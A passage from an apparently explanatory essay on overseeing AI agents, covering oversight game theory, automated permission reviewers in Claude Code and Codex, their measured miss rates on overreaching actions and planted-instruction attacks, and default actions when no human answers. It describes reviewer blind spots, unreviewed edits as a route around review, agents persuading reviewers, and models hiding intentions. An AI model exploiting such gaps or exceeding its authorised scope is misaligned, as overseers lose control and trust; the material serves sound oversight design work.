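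Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on how many of the real gaps in their instructions they ask about and how many of their questions concern a real gap. Frontier models did badly, but training a fairly small model on this score improved both its questions and its results, including in a type of work it hadn't trained on.

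### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies what incentive an agent has to ask when it knows it should. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer on top of it either *plays* (goes ahead) or *asks*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

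The human therefore cannot override an agent that plays, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations in which forcing an agent to stop is impossible or too expensive.

In the main version, both players receive the same payoff. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a little whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. One of the experiments set these losses at 50, 0.1 and 0.1. For an unsafe action, the payoffs are then:

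| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

For a safe action, the best result is for the agent to play and the human to trust, which costs nothing.

The main theorem is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. This holds under two conditions. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, meaning that whenever one player changes behaviour, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function shared by both players. Second, apart from this function, the human must gain nothing from being asked more often. The theorem follows because if the agent gains by playing, the function rises. The human's payoff rises by the same amount, plus any separate benefit from not being asked, which by the second condition can't be negative.

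Giving both players the same payoff satisfies both conditions but makes the theorem nearly trivial, since anything good for the agent is then good for the human by definition. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for designers to meet and don't show that ordinary agents meet them. An agent trained mainly to finish its tasks may well not meet them.

A weaker guarantee covers agents whose payoffs differ slightly from the human's. If each player's payoff departs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight each player gives the next step relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so a κ of only 0.125 would allow a loss of 50, as much as an unsafe action causes.

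Under the payoffs in the table, the agent and the human can also respond sensibly to each other and still let the unsafe action go ahead. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and prevents nothing, so it should play. If the agent always plays, overseeing lowers the human's payoff by 0.1 and prevents nothing, so she should trust. An overseer who approves requests by habit is in effect always trusting, and an agent trained alongside her could learn not to ask.

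That didn't happen in Overman and Bayati's experiments. In a simple grid world with patches of lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players intervened at 28.2% of steps. They also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human overseer, on 114 scenarios with tools such as email and smart locks, and tested them on 30 others. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. But the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps, a far higher rate than real reviewers have ever achieved.

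If the wholesaler's payment software holds every large payment until the overseer approves it, the overseer doesn't need to rely on the agent's willingness to ask.

### When an honest warning goes unheeded

An agent may stay silent about a danger even if it shares the human's goals exactly. In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the human knows how much she cares about each outcome.

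In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the expected payoff is 430. If a bracket is broken, it is −840, because the stack will probably topple. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance that it's broken at 30%, so her expected payoff is 49. She would intervene only if she thought the chance was above about 34%.

The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. But asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects her to approve the action, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would know from the question alone that there was one, and she would stop the robot however safe she had thought the shelf was. The robot isn't certain that she minds toppled stacks enough to stop it, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is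 above 12%. If that chance is 50%, the shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposed action.

If the situation repeats, the operator can learn to take the danger seriously by watching stacks fall, but that means losing stacks. The robot can instead ask even though she will ignore it the first time, so that she heeds the next question. Tong shows that if she is likely enough to care, this is better than never asking, but doesn't work out the best combination of the two approaches.

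Useless questions therefore do harm beyond the time they take. If half of an agent's questions are about things the overseer has already told it, she has good reason to ignore the next one. A company can help keep warnings from being ignored by giving the agent one way to report a specific danger and another to request routine confirmation, and by checking that it rarely uses the first.

### Asking the AI whether it should continue

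*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) considers an AI that only partly shares the user's goals. The AI knows how reliable it is on the task, but the user doesn't. It reports whether it is willing to continue. If it says no, the user does the rest herself. If it says yes, she decides how much to hand over, up to a limit built into the product.

Doing the work herself is worth 1 to her. Having the AI do it without errors is worth more, say 1.5, and any errors reduce that value. She therefore wants the AI to continue only if its expected loss from errors is below 0.5. The AI's objective also includes the quality of the result, but it leaves out the 1 that she gives up by not doing the work herself, so the AI offers to continue whenever its expected loss is below 1.5. When the expected loss is between 0.5 and 1.5, the AI offers to continue even though she would be better off doing the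 work herself.

She can't tell good offers from bad ones, so she has to accept or refuse them all. Suppose the AI offers to do all her tasks, and its expected loss is 0.2 on half of them and 0.7 on the other half. She gains 0.3 on the first kind and loses 0.2 on the second, an average gain of 0.05, so she accepts. If the AI handed back the second kind, her average gain would be 0.15.

Caro-Burnett mainly asks how a company should design and price such products, and concludes that it should sell more autonomy together with richer tools for guiding and checking the AI. Better tools reduce errors, but they can also lead less reliable AIs to continue. Once AIs are precise enough in general, they all accept every product the company sells, so the user learns nothing from their acceptance. The company may still limit autonomy, but in the model it does so partly to stop its best customers from switching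 to a cheaper product, so users would be wrong to treat that limit as a safety measure.

Caro-Burnett suggests giving the AI credit for handing work back. For example, a hospital could credit an AI that reviews insurance claims whenever it refers a claim that a human would handle better. In the numerical example, a credit of 1 would make the AI hand back exactly the tasks the user should do herself. A credit of 1.4 would be too high. The AI would continue only if its expected loss was below 0.1, so it would hand back even tasks it does better than she can.

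## Giving routine decisions to an automated reviewer

Agents often fail to ask when they should, so a company may prefer to have a second model check each action before it runs. An automated reviewer can examine thousands of actions a day, which lets the overseer concentrate on the few that most need her attention.

The best-documented example is *auto mode* in Claude Code. Anthropic described its design in March 2026. By November, new terminal sessions started in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

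### The order of decision

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the later documentation describe a fixed order:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can forbid an action, allow it or require her approval. Auto mode suspends any rule that would allow almost every command, because the reviewer would then never see the most dangerous ones.
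2. Actions that only read, such as searching a file, go ahead.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, apart from a few protected files. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files, so they can find and reverse a bad edit.
4. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most system commands and changes outside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. On ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%.

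The reasoning stage increases misses, because it can only release actions that the filter has flagged, and some of the actions it releases are dangerous. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share let through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. If the reviewer blocks actions repeatedly, the human becomes involved again.

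The reviewer also checks the instructions when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent sees these instructions as a request from the user, even if the first agent made them up.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. The software hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also hides the agent's tool results, since a web page or document can contain instructions planted by an outsider.

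Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also saw the agent's explanations and the results, it got worse at judging overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's account influenced it. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the results means they can't mislead the reviewer, but it also keeps the reviewer from noticing anything suspicious in them. If the wholesaler's agent reads a forged letter and then tries to change a supplier's bank details, a reviewer that hasn't seen the letter can only judge whether anyone asked the agent to make the change.

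### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published the first three results below in March 2026 and the other two in August.

| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 actions from employees' real work | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions let through | 52 real cases that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside let through | 1,000 invented cases | 5.7% |
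| Attacks let through | Invented attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | Real sessions from May and June that safety systems had flagged | 2.4% in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

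The AI safety company Apollo Research supplied the invented attacks. Anthropic saw some of them and improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The improvement carried over to a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% miss rate isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

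In the comparison of flagged sessions, auto mode did better at every level of severity. But the percentages don't show how common harm was across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Session length could bias the comparison against auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so an auto-mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

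Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions failed in auto mode. The software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation. The result also shows little about the reviewer, which had almost nothing to stop. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when they ran without permission checks.

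### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer might then let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not asked for. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

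Under the reviewer's instructions, whatever the agent chose by itself was already unauthorised until the user said otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By November, the documented rules were stricter. Anthropic explains that to clear a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. Her approval normally covers one action. For some categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, the reviewer is supposed to refuse even if she agrees.

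In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files and branches, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions on forbidden targets, or 81%. Of the 142, 51 skipped the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. The reviewer examined the other 91 and let through 64, or 70%.

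The unreviewed edits are a weak point in the order of decision. An edit to a draft is easy to reverse, but some project files control things outside the project. If the wholesaler kept suppliers' bank details in a spreadsheet in the agent's working folder, the agent could change them without review.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents in November, using the same 128 requests. While the agents worked, Claude Code's reviewer let through 54% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 93% for OpenAI's Codex and 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating exactly what the agent could touch.

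| | Out-of-scope actions | Let through, original request | Let through, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures are rough. Its reviewer let through 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds with the original requests.

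For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the user might have asked the agent to delete old files, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. No reviewer could have known that rule, although a cautious one could have blocked the action because the request was unclear. The high miss rates therefore reflect the vague requests as much as the reviewers, and they don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. The 8% to 26% is a best case, because the researchers took their statements of scope from the answer key, whereas users will forget some restrictions.

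Stronger models didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer let through 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. More evidence helped once the scope was clear. In a common test, nine models acting as reviewers let through 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they saw only the command, but 4% when they also saw the tool results that showed whose job it was. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see tool results, as a protection against planted instructions.

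### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user before doing anything outside it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* mode, a separate agent answers those requests instead, but the limits on what Codex may do stay the same.

In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, the automated reviewer examined the 720 actions that fell outside the sandbox. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who therefore had three requests to answer instead of 720.

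As with people, a high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is careful. OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a useful test, so Trębacz and colleagues used invented ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions that overreached. It denied 99.3% of the actions that resulted from planted instructions in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and data tampering.

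OpenAI's reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's. It reads tool results and the messages Codex shows the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up. This gives it more evidence about what an action would affect, but also more material that might mislead it.

The reviewer also weighs permission against risk. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Yang and colleagues found that, even with the scope stated, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. That may limit serious losses, but someone who has told an agent to leave a colleague's files alone expects it to obey even when the files are easy to restore.

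Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### What the wholesaler could gain

Suppose the wholesaler gives its 990 routine and middling actions to an automated reviewer with the March error rates, and the overseer spends 120 minutes on the ten high-stakes actions. The reviewer lets through 17% of the $1,980 in expected losses from the 990 actions, or about $337 a day. Another $2,000 remains after the overseer's own reviews, for a total of $2,337. Without the reviewer, her best plan took 240 minutes and left $3,500 in expected losses.

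She would have little reason to keep reviewing middling actions herself. After the automated review, each has an expected loss of $3.40. Her review would prevent at most $2.72 of that and would cost $6.

The reviewer would block five or six actions a day. About 27% of them would be harmful, compared with 0.18% of all the actions it examines, so they are much more worth her time to read than ordinary requests. But she should normally release one only after checking it another way, such as by phoning the supplier. The harmless blocked actions are worth only about $29 a day in total. If she released everything that looked fine to her, with her usual 80% catch rate, the harmful actions she missed would cause expected losses of about $329 a day.

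All this depends on the reviewer rarely blocking harmless actions. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 19.8% of the safe actions in their test. At that rate, the reviewer would block almost 200 harmless actions a day at the wholesaler. Reviewing them would take more than four hours, and leaving them blocked would cost about $1,420 in lost work. If its requests were as vague as those in the test, the company would do better to keep its old plan.

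### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent. The two usually come from the same company, and in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code they were the same model. Claude Code normally uses a fixed model as the reviewer, but it can fall back on the agent's own model if the fixed one is unavailable. If the agent takes "the old jobs" to include a colleague's jobs, a similar model may well read the request the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps it from persuading the reviewer, but both can still make the same mistake independently.

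Using another company's model may not solve this. The nine models in the common test, which included Claude and GPT models, all lacked the same information, and they let through between 29% and 87% of out-of-scope actions under the original requests.

People share some of these blind spots. Anthropic's testers stopped 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Having a person check the commands the reviewer approves therefore adds less protection than you would expect from the two separate catch rates.

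### Whether people stop looking

When an automated reviewer approves an action, the agent proceeds by default instead of waiting for a person, so people have little reason to look. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from ten at night until five in the morning. At the wholesaler, the reviewer would approve almost a thousand actions a day and miss a harmful one about once every three days, so nobody would keep reading the approvals for long.

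How much this matters depends on how carefully users reviewed actions before. In its March post, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The tester study suggests that the second group is small. The automated reviewer takes away very little protection from users who were already approving everything by habit.

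That reasoning doesn't apply to actions that a person would actually examine. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action himself when he works on such systems. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful, or more satisfied, than most.

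Reserving high-stakes actions for a person works only if that person reviews them carefully. If the wholesaler's overseer clicks "approve" on large payments after three seconds, the company would do better to have the automated reviewer check those too.

### From approving actions to setting boundaries

With routine approvals gone, the overseer's main job is to decide in advance what the agent may do. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that this is worth her time. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the clear boundary prevented mistakes that the reviewers would often have missed. The share of tasks that ended as they should also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

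The statements were short. One let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user named Alex and to one piece of software. The wholesaler's overseer could write: "Correct entries for this month's invoices. Order only from existing suppliers, up to $2,000. Never change bank details."

The last sentence should also be a rule in the software, because a rule that forbids the action stays in force however long the conversation gets. Claude Code's reviewer treats limits stated in conversation as a reason to block an action, but it finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens the conversation to save space.

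The rest of her job is reviewing exceptions. Each blocked action is either something the agent shouldn't have tried or a sign that a boundary is in the wrong place. If the automated reviewer keeps stopping the same harmless command, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary with a narrow rule for that command. She may have to look for these cases, because an agent that finds another route carries on without asking her. Codex lets a user approve a denied action for one retry, but the automated reviewer examines it again and can still refuse.

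Some software teams now divide the checking of finished code in a similar way. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) explains that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, a model rates the risk of each proposed change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team tries to minimise the time people spend on review without causing more incidents or having to reverse more changes. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a system at Meta that accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a model.

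Between June and September, the number of changes that Anthropic's team accepted more than doubled, while the share it reversed fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. The team also introduced several other checks, so the risk rating may not have caused the drop, and the reversals include only faults that somebody noticed.

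## What should happen when nobody answers

Some actions need a person's approval however well an overseer sets the boundaries, and sometimes nobody is available to give it. A request sent at five on a Friday afternoon may wait 64 hours. The company has six main options. It can let the action proceed, hold it or cancel it. It can have the agent do something similar that is easier to reverse. It can pass the request to another reviewer, human or automated. Or it can have software predict what the overseer would have said, and act on the prediction.

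### Proceed, hold or cancel

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, v its value if it is harmless and L the loss if it is harmful. The three simplest defaults are then worth, on average:

proceed = (1 − p) × v − p × L

hold = (1 − p) × (v − hourly cost of delay × expected wait) − p × (1 − catch rate) × L − cost of the review

cancel = 0

When the company holds an action for review, the action loses value while it waits, the reviewer approves some harmful actions, and her time costs money. With the wholesaler's figures and a catch rate of 80%, the defaults compare as follows.

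| | Routine | Middling | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $4.80 | $9.70 | −$608 |
| Hold, if she answers at once | $3.46 | $19.70 | $174 |
| Value lost per hour on hold | not counted | $1.98 | $19.60 |
| Cancel | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best default | Proceed | Hold if she should answer within about 5 hours, otherwise proceed | Hold if she should answer within about 9 hours, otherwise cancel |

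Routine actions should proceed even when the overseer is available, because a review costs $1.50 and prevents 16 cents of loss. The choice between proceeding and cancelling matters most for the ten high-stakes actions. If nobody is available all day, the company loses about $890 by letting everything proceed, but makes about $5,190 by cancelling those ten and letting the other 990 proceed.

The time limits depend on how much her time is worth. When she has only 240 minutes a day, each minute is worth $4. At that value, holding a medium-stakes action for her answer is no better than letting it proceed, even if she answers at once, and the limit for high-stakes actions drops to just over seven hours.

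The results depend even more on how well the reviewer checks each action. If she catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, holding a high-stakes action loses an average of $490 even if she answers immediately. She has to catch at least 63% for holding to be better than cancelling. A company that holds large payments for a reviewer who barely reads them would do better not to let the agent make such payments at all.

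The assumption that cancelling does zero harm may also be wrong. Cancelling a payment does harm if the unpaid supplier would stop deliveries. If that harm averages more than $608, even letting the payment proceed unreviewed is better than cancelling it.

### Refusing unless someone has given permission

The standard default in computer security is to refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended this principle, which they called *fail-safe defaults*, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

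Their main argument is that people are more likely to notice mistakes in a list of what is permitted than in a list of what is forbidden. Whoever writes the rules for a large system will overlook something. If they leave out something that should be permitted, the system blocks somebody's legitimate work, and that person complains. An omission from a list of what is forbidden lets in somebody who should be kept out, and perhaps nobody ever finds out. In the wholesaler's case, a supplier will phone the office if the software wrongly blocks its payment, but a fraudster who gets paid will not report the mistake.

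The argument for a strict default is weaker when refusals are frequent, because people find ways around them. Many Claude Code users did so by writing rules that permit almost anything. A strict default gives no protection once people switch it off. Saltzer and Schroeder partly anticipated this problem, since another of their principles is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

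The principle also leaves out the cost of refusing. Refusing the wholesaler's 900 routine actions whenever nobody answers would give up about $4,300 a day to avoid $180 of expected loss. Fail-safe defaults make most sense for actions the company has never classified. The company can list the routine types that may proceed and have the software hold everything it doesn't recognise.

### What an expired timer should change

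Many systems set a timer on each request and apply a fallback when it runs out. A payment is no safer after an hour without an answer, so an expired timer should change the decision only if it changes how much longer the company expects to wait or how much the action is still worth.

An agent can learn a good deal about the remaining wait from an overseer's silence. Suppose that at five in the afternoon an agent drafts a message committing the company to an order. There is an 80% chance that the overseer is still at her desk. If she is, she takes 15 minutes to answer on average and is equally likely to answer at any moment. Otherwise she has gone home and will answer at nine the next morning. The expected wait is 3.4 hours, so the company should hold the message. After an hour of silence, the chance that she has gone home is 93% and the expected remaining wait is 14 hours, so the company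 should now send the message.

Sending the message at once is worth $9.70, holding it until she answers is worth $12.97 on average, and holding it for one hour and then sending it is worth $16.77. In general, waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by the value the answer would add, exceeds the cost of waiting.

If she instead answers at random times throughout the day, with an average wait of three hours, then after an hour of silence the expected remaining wait is still three hours, and the message should stay on hold.

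The action's value changes too. After five hours, the order is worth $20 instead of $30, which no longer exceeds the $20 expected loss from sending the message without review. Automatically sending the message after six hours would lose the company $2.18 on average. If nobody has answered by then and nobody is about to, the agent should drop the order.

A high-stakes payment should expire after about nine hours, when it is no longer worth reviewing. Holding it until then is no worse than cancelling it, and the overseer may come back in time to review it. The company should cancel earlier only if it knows she won't be back by then, so that somebody can make other arrangements with the supplier.

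Letting an agent act alone when a timer runs out can work badly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), by Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, describes software assistants that the three and their colleagues at the University of Southern California used to reschedule meetings and find speakers. An early version learned from each user's past choices when to ask and when to act alone. If the user didn't answer in time, it acted on its best guess. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because Pynadath hadn't replied. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

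Their solution was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a plan for who holds the decision, in what order, and for how long. For example, the assistant might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time, ask again, and decide for itself only if the user still hadn't answered. The assistant chose the sequence by weighing how likely the user was to answer at each point, how much better the user's decision would be than its own, and how much the wait would inconvenience everyone else.

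The option to extend the deadline is the most useful part of the strategy for agents today. The wholesaler's agent could ask a supplier to keep an offer open until the morning, which might do far less harm than either sending the order without review or losing it. But the strategy needs good estimates. An assistant that overestimates the quality of its own decisions will take control back too soon, and it may be most overconfident in the unusual cases where the user's judgment matters most.

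### A smaller step or another reviewer

Often the agent can take an action that preserves most of the value and can still be undone. Suppose the supplier offers a right to cancel for an extra $5, which reduces the loss from a bad order from $2,000 to $200. Placing the order on those terms is worth $22.70 without any review, more than holding the message for an overseer who answers immediately. The substitute must be reversible, though, so drafting an email qualifies but sending it and planning to apologise later does not.

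When an action comes in amounts, the company can also limit how far the agent departs from a tested procedure. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, combines the two:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × recommendation of a validated method

The weight α runs from zero, where only the validated method counts, to one, where only the AI's recommendation does. It depends on the AI's track record and the risks involved, and the AI can't raise it just by reporting more confidence. Suppose an agent recommends ordering 500 boxes and the validated method gives 300. If α is a quarter, the company orders 350.

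In Dixon's simulations, adjusting the weight as evidence arrived scored best when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the validated method did better. The approach suits quantities such as orders and investments, but it doesn't help decide whether a bank account belongs to a supplier or a fraudster, because half a payment sent to a fraudster is still a loss.

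A company can also pass the request to a second reviewer. This shortens the wait, but the second reviewer may know less about the case. For a high-stakes payment, a second reviewer who answers at once and costs nothing must catch at least 61% of harmful payments to be better than cancelling. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 83% of Claude's overreaching actions, and a reviewer that stopped the same share of harmful payments would be well above that threshold. But those actions were cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and the same reviewer might recognise far fewer forged invoices. The company would need to know the reviewer's catch rate on payments before letting it release them at night.

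### A default as a threat

A default also matters when the overseer is present, because it takes effect if she rejects the agent's proposal. The economist Tymofiy Mylovanov studied this in *Veto-based delegation* (2008). In his model, an agent knows more than the person it works for and wants something slightly different, and payments can't be used to align their interests. He showed that the person can do as well with a veto as with the best set of detailed rules, as long as she chooses in advance the default that follows a veto.

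Suppose an agent plans the wholesaler's daily advertising and always wants to spend $100 more than is right. The right amount is anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The manager can accept or veto the agent's proposal. If a veto means no advertising, her threat to veto is weak. When the right amount is $850 and the agent proposes $950, she accepts, because spending nothing would be much worse. If a veto instead means spending $900, she can refuse the $950 and get closer to the right amount. When the right amount is $500, the agent proposes $600, and she accepts under either default.

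An overseer who must either approve an agent's flawed plan or lose a day's work will approve a lot of flawed plans. A decent fallback, such as last month's plan, makes it easier for her to refuse, which is a reason not to make cancellation the only alternative to approval.

But the model assumes that she always considers the proposal, and a default that works well as a threat can work badly when she is away. If the company spent $900 whenever she didn't answer, it would miss the right amount by $410 on average, compared with $250 if it spent $500. The company should choose separate defaults for refusals and silence. The argument also depends on the agent anticipating her veto and adjusting its proposals, so it doesn't apply to mistakes such as misreading an invoice.

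### Acting on what the overseer would have said

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to base a system's decisions on a person's judgment without making each one wait for an answer. In his essay *Human in the counterfactual loop*, the system predicts what the person would decide if asked. Occasionally, at random, it asks and follows the answer. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction. The real answers are used to train and check the predictions.

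If the software could predict the overseer's answers perfectly, this would be the best default. A high-stakes payment would be worth $192, more than the $174 from an immediate review, because the company would get her judgment without using her time. A middling action would be worth $25.70 instead of $19.70.

But a perfect prediction would include her mistakes. If she approves nearly everything without reading, the software will learn to do the same. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a perfectly predicted review of a high-stakes payment would lose $472 on average. The software should predict what she would say after carefully reviewing the evidence, so the sampled questions have to get that kind of review.

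The samples would also include few harmful actions for the software to learn from. If it asked about 5% of the wholesaler's 100 middling and high-stakes actions, she would see a harmful one about every 18 days. Within weeks it could learn ordinary preferences, such as which suppliers she favours, but it would have almost no examples of how she responds to fraud. Predicted answers are therefore much better suited to frequent questions about her preferences than to rare ones about safety.

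### Overestimating how alike we are

Even without such software, people who let an agent proceed expect it to choose roughly what they would have chosen. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) models what happens when this expectation is too optimistic.

In the model, a person can use attention to study a decision, delegate it to an AI, or take the fixed action that seems best without study. The loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the right one. Suppose the right order for a product varies around the usual quantity with a standard deviation of ten boxes. Always ordering the usual quantity then loses 100 points on average. An AI that is 12 boxes off loses 144, so the buyer should not delegate to it. The buyer should study the decision if the attention this takes is worth less than 100 points, and otherwise order the usual quantity.

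If she notices only 15% of the AI's bias, she expects it to be 1.8 boxes off and to lose about 3 points. She therefore delegates whenever studying would lose her more points than that. As a result, she gives the task too little attention and also gives up a safe default that would have served her better than the AI.

He and colleagues also show that a better AI can leave such a person worse off. If the AI were 67 boxes off, she would expect it to be just over ten boxes off and would never delegate. If an update reduced the error to 66 boxes, she would expect slightly less than ten and would delegate whenever studying was demanding enough, losing 4,356 points instead of 100. The update harms her because it barely improves the AI but leads her to start delegating to it.

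The 15% is close to the results of their experiment. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices, such as how much of a sum to risk or give away. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. On a scale where 0 means the average prediction matched people's choices and 1 means it matched the AI's, the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In one task, people could give away part of 100 tokens, and the recipient got two tokens for each one given. People gave 29 on average and predicted that the AI would give 33, but it gave 64.

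People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. In most tasks, a person who chose ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would choose three and a half to five tokens more. Experience with AI made no clear difference. In a follow-up, 300 new participants projected their own choices onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues expect that newer models may behave more as people think they do. They consider the personal effect more likely to last, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI. Small bets and gifts are also very different from supplier payments, and the AI knew nothing about the user it was choosing for. Still, the results are a good reason not to set a default by asking the overseer whether the agent would do what she would do. She can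 instead compare its past choices with her own.

She should also do this for one kind of action at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that delegating every possible decision to an AI is rational only if its values and beliefs match one's own almost perfectly. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires a much looser match, because the AI's greater accuracy can make up for somewhat different goals. For example, it can be sensible to let a financial adviser choose investments despite disliking the fees.

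Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI with more options also faces different problems, so its record on one set of decisions may not predict how well it handles others. An agent that has handled orders well for a year may deserve to keep processing them when nobody answers. If the company then lets it negotiate credit, that is a new kind of decision and needs its own default.

### The fallbacks in Claude Code

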